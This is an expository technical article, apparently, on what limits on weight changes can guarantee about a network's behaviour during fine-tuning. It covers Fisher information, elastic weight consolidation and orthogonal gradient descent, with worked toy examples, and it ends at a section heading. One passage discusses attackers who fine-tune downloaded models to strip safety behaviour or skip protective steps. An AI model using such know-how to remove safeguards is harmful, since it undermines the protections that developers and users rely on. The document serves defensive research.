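# What limits on weight changes can and cannot guarantee about a model's behavior

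## Weights, behavior and what a guarantee must state

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The function depends on many numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set by training. Most networks are trained more than once. For example, a developer may build a general model, then train it further on medical questions, a customer's documents or examples of how to refuse a harmful request. Each further round can damage what earlier rounds put in place. Weight constraints are one family of remedies. They limit how the weights may change by penalizing some changes, freezing some weights, removing part of each update (projection) or confining the weights to a permitted region. Developers care about the network's outputs, but these constraints act on its weights, and it takes both mathematics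 and experiment to find out how much they guarantee about the outputs.

### Training as movement through a space

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) sets out the standard description of a network as layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The whole network is a function f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all weights. With n weights, θ is a point in n-dimensional space, and every point in that space is a complete network with its own behavior. For large language models, n is in the billions.

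A loss function measures how far an output is from the desired one. Training adjusts the weights θ to reach a low average loss over the training examples. The gradient of that average gives its slope with respect to each weight, and the loss falls fastest per unit of distance in the opposite direction. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained network, using new data. Unless someone adds a term for the old data, each step is computed from the loss on the new data alone.

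Forgetting is the loss of an old behavior as a side effect of training on something else. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes the severe form, in which a network abruptly loses task A while learning task B because the weights that mattered for A change to suit B. Determining whether a network has forgotten a behavior requires a behavior specification, a stated property of the outputs on stated inputs, such as at least 95% accuracy on task A.

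### A network with three weights

A very small network is enough to show most of the difficulties:

f(x) = (ab + c)x

Two layers multiply the input by a and then by b, and c is the weight on a direct connection from input to output. If a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0, then f(1) = 6, and we treat this output as the behavior to preserve.

Moving the weights to a = 1, b = 6 covers a distance of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16 but leaves the output unchanged for every input. Moving them to a = 2, b = 2 covers a distance of only 1 but lowers f(1) to 4. A larger weight change can therefore affect behavior less than a smaller one.

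Real networks' weights can also change without changing the function they compute. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that in any two-layer linear network, one can multiply the first layer by an invertible matrix and the second by its inverse without altering the function. The change from (2, 3) to (1, 6) is the one-unit case, where the matrix is ½. The query and key weights in a language model's attention layers can be changed in the same way.

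If a network's outputs change by at most L per unit of distance in the weights (L is a Lipschitz constant), two networks whose weights are a distance r apart differ in their outputs by at most Lr. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves this and adds that the converse can fail, because swapping hidden neurons can change the weights a lot without changing the function the network computes.

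Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measured how distance in weights relates to distance in outputs in practice. They trained an image classifier from three random starting points on 5,000 small photographs. The three runs began far apart in weight space and drifted further apart, but their outputs began in almost the same place and followed nearly the same path through early training. For most of training, the distance the weights moved between one pass through the data and the next correlated negatively with the distance the outputs moved.

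### What a small change does to an output

For a small change Δθ in the weights, the Taylor expansion gives the new output as a sum of terms of rising order:

f(x, θ + Δθ) = f(x, θ) + ∇f · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ + …

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and ∇f · Δθ is the first-order term. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the term containing it is the second-order term. The dots stand for terms in third and higher powers of the change. Halving the step halves the first-order term and quarters the second-order term, which is why methods that use only the first-order term work for small enough steps.

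In the small network at x = 1 the gradient is (b, a, 1) = (3, 2, 1), and the expansion stops after the second order, so it is exact:

change in f(1) = 3Δa + 2Δb + Δc + ΔaΔb

| New weights (a, b, c) | Distance | First-order term | Second-order term | New f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6, 0) | 3.16 | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| (2.2, 2.7, 0) | 0.36 | 0 | −0.06 | 5.94 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 3.61 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

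The last two moves are in the same direction, along which the first-order term is zero. A short step in that direction raises the loss by 0.06, while a step ten times as long raises it by a hundred times as much and destroys the behavior.

Applying the same expansion to the old task's loss gives a formula for forgetting. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) expresses forgetting in terms of the old loss's derivatives at the old weights, with an error that grows as a power of the distance moved. If the old training ended at a local minimum, the gradient of the old loss is zero there, so all forgetting comes from the second-order and higher terms, as *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) points out. The gradient of an output can still be nonzero at that minimum. In the small network, it is (3, 2, 1) even when the target is exactly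 6.

*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) splits the change in a network's outputs exactly into three parts: the first-order response, a polynomial that collects the interactions between changes in different layers, and a remainder that arises because activation functions are nonlinear. In the small network, ΔaΔb is the interaction between layers, and the remainder is zero because there is no activation function. In the paper's networks, which were trained on handwritten digits, the interactions between layers dominated the part of the change beyond first order throughout training.

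Changes that are harmless one layer at a time can therefore do harm together. With the weights a = 0, b = 0 and c = 6, f(1) is again 6. Changing only a or only b has no effect, but setting both to 1 gives 7. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found this problem in networks trained on only 1,000 images. The harmless single-layer changes spanned 13,034 dimensions but were not harmless in combination, and two ways of building a jointly safe set kept 6,719 and 7,999 dimensions. In small networks trained on the full data, the single-layer changes were also harmless in combination. Lanzillotta and Hofmann also found large regions in which the outputs on a given dataset stay almost constant. In one example, the median distance that the weights could move within such a region was about 300 times the distance in a generic direction. The gradient at one point is not enough to determine how far these regions extend.

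### Fisher information

Many networks output probabilities. A language model, for example, assigns one to every possible next token. The natural measure of change for such networks is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old output distributions, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from one of the distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

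Fisher information connects this divergence to the weights. With p(y | x, θ) for the probability the network gives to output y, the Fisher information matrix is

F = E[ ∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ ]

where the average runs over inputs x from the data and outputs y drawn from the network's own distribution. The diagonal entry for a weight is large when small changes to that weight strongly alter the log-probabilities. The other entries record how pairs of weights act together. Many programs plug in the training labels in place of outputs drawn from the network. Martens calls the result the empirical Fisher and considers it a much poorer guide to curvature.

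Now expand the divergence between the networks at θ + d and at θ in powers of d. The constant term is zero, because at d = 0 the networks are identical. The first-order term is zero too: a quantity that is never negative and equals zero at d = 0 has a minimum there, and a smooth function is level at its minimum. The second derivative at that point is the expected Hessian of −log p, which equals F. So

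KL = ½ dᵀ F d + terms of third order and higher

and to leading order the divergence is half the quadratic form of the weight change in the Fisher matrix.

If f(1) in the small network is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher estimate is ½(3Δa + 2Δb + Δc)², half the square of the first-order term. The true divergence is half the square of the actual change in f(1). Both equal 2 for the move to (2, 2, 0). For the harmless move to (1, 6, 0), the estimate is 4.5 and the true divergence is 0. For the harmful move to (4, 0, 0), the estimate is 0 and the true divergence is 18. Martens says that the geometric interpretation of the Fisher matrix holds only in the limit of very small steps.

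Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared such measures as predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. Weight change weighted by Fisher information explained 58%, and the sum of absolute weight changes explained 34%. Some small weight changes caused forgetting when some larger ones did not. In their language models, KL explained 71% of the variance. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), using different models and tasks, found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and the performance drop on other tasks. Output divergence seems to predict forgetting better than weight change does, but how well it does so depends on the setting, and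 neither result puts a bound on forgetting.

### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally remove a behavior. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two open models, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. Mixing harmful examples into the data increased compliance further. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filtering out harmful training examples does little when the data is benign, because there is nothing overtly harmful to remove.

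An adaptive attacker knows the defense and trains the model to defeat it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attackers by their access and knowledge. Some can only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service and watch the outputs. An attacker may know about the task, the training configuration and the defense itself. When a developer publishes the weights, whoever downloads them also chooses the learning rate, the data and the number of steps. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) stresses that the attacker alone controls the number of steps, or training budget.

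A test on typical fine-tuning data is useful evidence about accidental loss in typical fine-tuning, but weak evidence about resistance to an attacker, who looks for the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide written for attacks on a model's inputs, calls tests against attacks not adapted to the defense "of very limited utility". Results from fine-tuning support this. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark that covers both benign and adversarial fine-tuning, papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial training steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

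### The five parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee about further training states the weight constraint, the behavior specification, the inputs it covers, the updates it covers and the probability that it is wrong. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that can include all five. An update procedure is safe at level δ if, for every possible new dataset, the updated network's expected score on the old task's input distribution is at most δ. Lower scores are better, as with one minus accuracy. The paper's method meets this definition by returning any proposed update to a certified region of weight space. The definition does not require the network to learn the new task, so a procedure that never changes the weights satisfies it if the original network's expected score is already at most δ.

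A guarantee must state a probability of error because nobody can test every input. Suppose the specification allows an error rate of at most 5%, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the model meets it. Hoeffding's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for bounded scores, requires the measured error to be below the threshold by at least √(ln(1/0.05) / 2N), where N is the number of independent held-out test examples. With 1,000 examples, the measured error must be about 1.1% or less. With fewer than 600, the inequality cannot establish the 5% limit at that confidence, even if the model makes no errors on the test.

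A guarantee must state which inputs it covers, because a region of weight space where outputs stay constant on one dataset may not be safe on another. Lanzillotta and Hofmann tested this for their single-layer directions by doubling a set of 10,000 images with new ones from the same source. In the hidden layers, 93.8 to 99.0% of the safe space remained safe. This is encouraging, but they tested only digit classifiers, and a guarantee for the original 10,000 images covers only those images.

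One can write out a full guarantee for the small network by hand. Suppose the weights must stay within distance 0.1 of (2, 3, 0). Everywhere in that ball, the gradient (b, a, 1) has length at most 3.84, so f(1) cannot change by more than 0.384. The constraint is the ball, and the specification is that f(1) stays between 5.6 and 6.4. The guarantee covers only the input x = 1 and applies to every update that ends inside the ball, whatever data produced it. The probability of error is zero. At x = 10, the same argument allows a change of up to 3.84.

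Freezing a and b, by contrast, does not guarantee the behavior, even though a program can enforce the rule perfectly and a proof that it holds takes one line. If the new data require f(1) = 4, training fits them by setting c to −2. This is rerouting, where the behavior changes through weights that the constraint leaves free. Most methods satisfy their own constraint by construction, so proving that the constraint holds is usually easy. Proving that the behavior holds takes a further argument that covers every weight setting the constraint permits, as the gradient bound does for the ball.

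Even that proof does not cover weights outside the permitted set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' procedure is safe for any data, including data chosen by an adversary, as long as someone carries out the step that returns the weights to the certified region. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can ensure that this happens, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the step.

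## Elastic weight consolidation: a penalty on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains a network on a new task while limiting changes to the weights that mattered for an old one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, then at DeepMind, introduced it, and researchers still use it as a standard baseline in work on forgetting. EWC adds a penalty that acts like a spring between each weight and its old value, so no weight is frozen. The spring is stiffer for weights with more Fisher information, which EWC uses to estimate how much each weight matters for the old task. The reasoning is that many weight settings perform equally well on a task, so a good solution to the new task probably lies close to the old solution.

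### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty by treating training as inference about the weights. Let D_A and D_B be the data for the old task A and the new task B. The posterior p(θ | D_A) is the probability of each weight setting given the old data. When the new data arrive, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second term contains everything the old data contribute, so a trainer who knew it exactly could throw the old data away and still find the weights that best fit both tasks. Nobody can compute this term for a real network, so EWC approximates it. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) explains the steps more fully than the original paper does.

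Training on task A ends at weights θ_A, where −log p(θ | D_A) has a local minimum. Its gradient is zero there, so apart from a constant the Taylor expansion begins with the second-order term:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A) + constant

A probability density whose logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, so this step replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. The Hessian H takes a lot of computation, but if the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is close to N_A F, where F is the Fisher matrix and N_A is the number of old training examples. The factor N_A appears because the log-posterior is a sum over examples and F is an average.

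Even F has n² entries for n weights, which makes a trillion for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the n diagonal entries F_i, and it replaces N_A with an adjustable strength λ. The loss for training on task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

The trainer has to store only the old weights and one importance value for each.

With the full Fisher matrix and λ = 1, the penalty would equal the leading-order approximation to the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, averaged over task A's inputs. So EWC is an attempt to limit changes in the model's outputs by penalizing changes in its weights.

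### Two changes with the same penalty

The three-weight network shows what the diagonal leaves out. Hold c at 0 and start from a = 2, b = 3, where f(1) = 6 and the gradient in a and b is (3, 2). If f(1) is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), and EWC keeps the 9 and the 4. With λ = 1:

| Change (Δa, Δb) | Diagonal penalty | Full-matrix penalty | New f(1) |
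|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.3) | 0.36 | 0 | 5.94 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 7.26 |
| (−1, 3) | 22.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, −3) | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The first two changes have the same diagonal penalty, although one barely moves the output and the other raises it by 1.26. The missing entry, 6, reflects how a and b act together. Raising both adds their effects, while raising one and lowering the other cancels them. The full matrix is clearly better for small changes.

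For large changes it can be worse, because it assigns no penalty to the last move, which destroys the behavior. The diagonal penalty is high for that move, but it is also high for any other large change to a or b, including the harmless move to (1, 6).

### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each new task used the same images with their pixels shuffled in a new random order, fixed for that task, so every task was equally hard but needed a different solution. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units trained on three such tasks in turn, making 20 passes through each dataset without returning to earlier ones. With plain gradient descent, it forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved performance on the first task much better but left the network too little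 freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. In a longer sequence, the error rate under EWC grew only modestly, while dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, did not scale to many tasks.

In *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, Heckel (2021) repeated the shuffled-digit experiment with ten tasks and found that EWC did almost as well as training on all the data at once. But an equal penalty finished only about 2% below the optimum once Heckel had tuned its strength separately for each layer's weights and biases. The diagonal was also a poor approximation of the full matrix in that network. The full matrix had rank at most 60,000, the number of training images, while its diagonal had rank 397,510, the number of weights. Good retention on this benchmark is therefore weak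 evidence that EWC identified the right weights.

In the more ambitious Atari experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues took 19 games that a network of the same general type could learn to play at human level when trained on one game alone. From these they drew ten sets of ten games and trained agents on each set from four random seeds. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Agents trained by plain gradient descent never learned to play more than one game at a time, and their totals stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several, but their totals were lower than ten separate networks would have achieved.

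Besides the penalty, the agents had game-specific biases and scaling factors in every layer, a store of recent play for each game, and a separate module that identified the game on the screen. The penalty, with λ = 400, began to protect a game only after 20 million frames of play. Games also came back several times in the schedule, so the experiment, though a real advance in 2017, does not measure how long a skill lasts without further practice.

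### When the diagonal fails

Heckel proves that training on task B with the full-matrix penalty gives exactly the same model as training on both datasets together, if the model's outputs are linear in its weights, the loss is squared error and λ = 1. Under these conditions the old loss is exactly quadratic, so the Taylor expansion has no error. Heckel extends a version of the guarantee to very wide networks, which behave almost linearly. But joint training finds the best compromise between the tasks, which can still harm performance on the old one. If the old data require f(1) = 6 and the new data require f(1) = 4, joint training gives f(1) = 5.

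Heckel also proves that the diagonal version can forget catastrophically under otherwise ideal conditions. The same failure appeared in an experiment where the model learned the digits in pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) and had to classify all the digits seen so far after each pair. EWC did not work at all, while a penalty built from a compressed form of the full matrix, with 100 rows per task, did almost as well as training on all the data. But the compressed matrix requires storing roughly 100 values per weight for every task, while the diagonal requires only one per weight regardless of the number of tasks.

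How well EWC works on split digits also depends on which behavior it has to preserve. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) trained a different network on pairs of digits, and it reached 99.1% accuracy with EWC and 85.4% without. The network had a separate output layer for each pair and was always told which pair a digit came from. Telling a 0 from a 1 when no other digit is possible is an easier behavior to preserve than recognizing a 0 among ten digits.

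In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In a model small enough to compute the whole Fisher matrix, the diagonal approximation had a relative error near 1.0, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. They argue that at high noise levels the gradients for different examples point almost along one line. The matrix is then close to rank one, like the small network's matrix for a single input, so one vector and a scaling factor can approximate it. At one noise level, the second-largest eigenvalue was only 2.2% of the largest.

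Wang and colleagues then trained models on successive groups of image classes, using each penalty alone and combined with replay. In replay, a frozen copy of the previous model generates images of the old classes, and the new model trains to match the copy's outputs on them. The table gives the average rise in FID from the time a model learned a task to the end of training. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so a smaller rise is better.

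| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal penalty alone | 51.1 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 34.2 |
| Rank-one penalty alone | 58.3 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 41.3 |
| Replay alone | 2.3 | 3.9 | 16.6 | 46.2 |
| Diagonal penalty and replay | 5.2 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Rank-one penalty and replay | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 15.2 |

Without replay, the more accurate matrix did not reduce forgetting on any dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute this to tasks whose good solutions lie in separate regions of weight space, so that no point near the old weights suits both tasks. The better matrix helps only when replay pulls training toward a shared region. This explanation fits the results, and it conflicts with EWC's original assumption that a good new solution lies near the old one.

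### Computing the Fisher information

Two implementations of EWC may use quite different importance values. The original paper did not describe the computation in detail or come with official code, and van de Ven found several versions in circulation. They differ in whether they take labels from the network's own predictions, as the definition requires, and in whether they square each example's gradient separately.

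Van de Ven compared five versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The network learned two classes at a time. Each figure is the average of 30 runs at that version's best penalty strength.

| Version | How it treats the labels | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All classes, weighted by predicted probability | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 images | The same, on a sample of the old data | 84.6% | 668 s |
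| Sampled | One label per image, drawn from the predictions | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | The correct label only | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched | Correct labels, with gradients summed over 128 images before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | None | 69.5% | 627 s |

Every version is far better than no penalty. The ranking among them is less certain, since the exact version leads the empirical one by 1.6 points and the standard errors are 0.65 and 0.77. The best penalty strength, λ, differs much more between versions. On the digit task, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude higher than the exact version did. Van de Ven recommends computing the exact values on fewer images when time is short, and warns against copying λ from another paper. Published values include 400 for the Atari agents, 15,000 for Wang and colleagues' diffusion models, and 0.5 for the EWC baseline in *Stability-Plasticity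 Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026). Readers can't tell from λ how strongly a program protected the old behavior unless they also know how the Fisher was computed.

A penalty based on the empirical Fisher doesn't protect the weights when the network fits its data exactly. In the small network, with squared error and a target of exactly 6, the loss gradient at f(1) = 6 is zero, so the empirical Fisher is also zero and the penalty permits any change. The true Fisher still has the entries 9 and 4, because it averages over outputs drawn from the network's distribution, and most of those differ from 6.

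Classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. In a network with two classes and a single output score, an example classified correctly with probability 0.5 contributes to the empirical Fisher in proportion to (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. One classified correctly with probability 0.99 contributes in proportion to 0.0001, or 2,500 times less. For the true Fisher, the factor is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, and the ratio is only about 25. The examples the network has learned best therefore get the least protection, though later training can still make the network forget them. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace EWC's poor results to these vanishing gradients and propose a correction for classifiers that reverses the network's output scores when estimating importance.

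*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) gives a more general account. Suppose the aim is to keep the loss on each old example unchanged. To first order, the change in an example's loss is its loss gradient times the weight change, and the average squared change is exactly the penalty with the empirical Fisher. A well-fitted example has a small loss gradient, so its loss is insensitive to small weight changes and it contributes little to the penalty. Wiest's correction divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the model's output, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero.

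The difference can be large when the data contain errors. In one experiment, Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset and trained a small network on it to separate two classes of points. Under the empirical Fisher, the mislabeled points supplied 78% of the total importance, so most of the penalty protected the network's response to mislabeled data. Under the corrected version, they supplied 5%.

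In practice the penalty can be negligible. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that when the Fisher values came from a fully trained model, the penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. The paper's solution was to compute the values earlier, at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still large. This gives the penalty an effect, but the values then measure importance in a network that has not finished learning the behavior. The paper's code also squared gradients after averaging them over batches, and near a minimum those averages approach zero even when the gradients of single examples do not. Using the exact Fisher would address this cause more directly than computing the values earlier.

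### More than two tasks

Huszár's main objection is that when a model learns a third task after tasks A and B, using a separate penalty for each earlier task counts A's data twice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had written that one could add such penalties, each centered on the weights at the end of its task. But the weights after B already reflect the penalty for A, so a penalty centered on them protects A as well.

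An example with a single weight, θ, shows this. Let the losses for tasks A, B and C be ½θ², ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 4)². Training on all three together gives θ = 2. Training in sequence gives θ = 0 after task A, then θ = 1 after task B with A's penalty. If task C then has two penalties, one centered on 0 and one on 1, the result is θ = 1.67, which is too close to task A's solution. Huszár derives a single penalty centered on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together. In this example the penalty is (θ − 1)², which gives θ = 2, the same as training on all three together. A single penalty also needs the same amount of storage regardless of the number of tasks.

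In a published reply in 2018, the method's developers defended their penalty as empirically valid. That defense concerns results and does not correct the double counting in the derivation. Huszár had already suggested that experiments might not reveal the bias because a trainer who tunes λ separately for each task can offset it by giving later tasks higher values. The single penalty is the better-founded choice, and van de Ven's comparison uses it.

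### Results in language models

Wiest also tested EWC on the language model Qwen2.5-3B, which learned three tasks from the TRACE benchmark in sequence: judging the stance of Chinese texts, classifying statements about monetary policy, and answering science questions. Without a penalty, the final average score was 0.576 and average forgetting was 0.114. EWC raised the score to 0.597 and reduced forgetting to 0.076, so about two-thirds of the forgetting remained. Correcting for gradient size did not help (0.594 and 0.082). A variant that also gave more weight to examples with unusual gradients did much better, with a score of 0.627 and forgetting of 0.005.

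Those figures come from the best configuration of each method. Wiest then ran a stricter comparison, choosing λ on validation data and testing once on separate data. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual renderings of objects, the gradient correction improved accuracy by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On the language tasks, the corrected and uncorrected versions performed about equally. The evidence for EWC in language models is therefore a modest reduction in accidental forgetting on a few tasks in a fairly small model. None of the tasks measured whether the model still refused harmful requests.

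### What the penalty bounds

One bound does follow from the penalized loss. At the start of training on task B the penalty is zero, so the total loss is L_B(θ_A), the old network's loss on the new task. If training ends with a total no higher than this, and L_B is never negative, then

Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)² ≤ 2 L_B(θ_A) / λ

The new weights must lie in a region around the old ones. This region is narrow along weights with high Fisher values and unbounded along weights with a Fisher value of zero. EWC comes with no proof that every weight setting in the region meets the behavior specification.

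The penalty is also soft, so a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh it. Suppose the new data's target for f(1) is 4 and training can change only c, which has a Fisher value of 1. The new loss is ½(2 + c)², the penalty is ½λc², and their sum is lowest at c = −2/(1 + λ). The output becomes 5 when λ = 1 and 5.8 when λ = 9. If the specification requires f(1) to stay between 5.6 and 6.4, then λ = 9 is enough. But if the new loss is 100 times larger, for instance because a program sums the losses of 100 identical examples instead of averaging them, the same λ gives 4.17, which is outside that range.

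The Fisher values are local as well, since they are computed at θ_A and stay fixed as the weights move. At a = 0, b = 0 and c = 6, changing a or b alone doesn't alter the output, so both have a Fisher value of zero. Training could set both to 3 without any penalty, and f(1) would rise from 6 to 15. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence of this problem in their own agents when they added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise that was smaller on weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, which supports the Fisher estimate as a rough guide. But noise confined to directions with no Fisher information, which should have done no damage, did as much as the Fisher-scaled noise. They concluded that the method underestimated the importance of certain weights.

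The importance values also depend on which old examples they are averaged over. A behavior that appears in 1% of the examples counts for only 1% of the average, and one that appears in none of them isn't counted. Wiest notes that a single averaged matrix can hide weights that matter only for a subset of inputs. For a rare but important behavior, such as refusing a particular kind of dangerous request, the examples used may matter more than the formula.

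All of these experiments concern accidental forgetting. Anyone who downloads a model can train it without the penalty. A company can apply the penalty when training happens on its own servers, but its customers still choose the data. The bound above grows with the original model's loss on those data, so no fixed λ confines the weights to the same region for every dataset a customer might upload.

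## Orthogonal gradient descent: updates that leave old outputs unchanged to first order

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes weight changes, whereas orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) forbids some directions of change and leaves the rest free. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. It forbids movement along the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples, the directions in which those outputs change fastest. A small weight change perpendicular to an output's gradient has no first-order effect on that output. OGD does not control the second-order and higher terms, so how well it works depends on how large they become.

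### The projection

When training on task A ends at weights θ_A, the trainer computes the gradient of each output for each old example. Each gradient is a list as long as the list of weights. A standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt, goes through these vectors in turn and subtracts from each one its components along those already processed, which leaves a set of mutually perpendicular vectors v₁, v₂, … that cover the same directions. During training on task B, the trainer computes the ordinary loss gradient g at each step and removes its component along every stored vector:

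g̃ = g − Σ (g · vᵢ / vᵢ · vᵢ) vᵢ

The weights then move a small distance along −g̃.

Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradients of the outputs rather than the loss. For examples the network already fits well, the loss gradient is close to zero, which also weakens the empirical Fisher in EWC. The output gradient still describes how changing the weights would change those examples' outputs.

Farajtabar and colleagues prove that a small enough step along −g̃ does not raise the loss on task B, because g̃ · g equals the squared length of g̃, which is never negative but can be zero. For example, in the small network with c held at 0, the stored gradient is (3, 2). If task B requires f(1) = 4, its loss gradient is (6, 4), and the projection removes all of it. The network learns nothing, which is the right result here because f(1) cannot be both 6 and 4.

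### Stored and recomputed gradients

A task that is compatible with the old one shows the method's weakness better. Give the small network a second output, h(x) = ax, taken directly from its first layer, and let task B ask for h(1) = 4. The weights a = 4 and b = 1.5 would satisfy both tasks. Task B's loss gradient involves only a, but once OGD has removed the component along (3, 2), the step points along (2, −3), so b falls as a rises. Moving by s times this direction gives a = 2 + 2s and b = 3 − 3s, and therefore

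f(1) = 6(1 − s²)

At s = 0.1, the old output f(1) is 5.94, so it has barely changed. But the network only learns task B at s = 1, where a = 4, b = 0 and f(1) = 0.

Taking smaller steps doesn't help, because the stored direction never changes and the weights follow the same straight line. Recomputing the gradient as the weights move does help, because the gradient at any point is (b, a) and the perpendicular direction, (a, −b), turns with the weights. A step of relative size ε multiplies a by 1 + ε and b by 1 − ε, so it multiplies f(1) by 1 − ε². The table shows the results as a rises from 2 to 4 in steps of equal relative size.

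| Gradient used | Steps | Final (a, b) | Final f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored at (2, 3) | Any number | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Recomputed at each step | 10 | (4, 1.42) | 5.70 |
| Recomputed at each step | 100 | (4, 1.49) | 5.97 |

With recomputation, taking ten times as many steps reduces the damage to about a tenth, and the path approaches the curve ab = 6, along which the old output is constant.

An output's gradient depends on both the input and the current weights, so recomputing it requires running the old examples through the network again. Farajtabar and colleagues assume that the old data are gone and use the gradients at θ_A as an approximation that holds for nearby weights. They call the resulting error an inherent limitation. A trainer who still has the data could recompute the gradients, but could also simply mix the old examples into the new training.

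### Results on handwritten digits

The 2019 experiments used MNIST digits and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The network learned five tasks in turn, with five passes through the data for each. The tasks were digits with shuffled pixels, digits rotated by 0 to 40 degrees, or pairs of digits with a separate output layer for each pair. OGD stored 200 gradients per task, keeping only the gradient of the correct class's output for each stored example to save memory. The table gives accuracy on the first task after training on all five. A-GEM, one of the methods compared, keeps 200 old examples and changes an update only when the update would raise their average loss.

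| Method | Shuffled | Rotated | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all tasks together | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 61.9% | 90.2% |
| No protection | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |

OGD preserved almost all of its accuracy on the digit pairs. On the other two sequences it lost well over ten points, though far less than unprotected training did. Storing more gradients raised accuracy on the first task in a two-task version of the rotated digits, from 76.4% with 20 gradients to 82.9% with 200 and 87.1% with 2,000. Large learning rates made OGD worse, as expected, because the method relies on the weights staying near θ_A. All the methods failed badly when the tasks were very different, for example when the rotation exceeded 90 degrees.

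OGD does not reliably outperform EWC. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a similar network on ten shuffled-digit tasks and measured an average accuracy of 90.0% with EWC and 82.6% with OGD. Both methods have settings to tune, so a comparison on shuffled digits may reflect the tuning more than the methods.

### A proof for nearly linear networks

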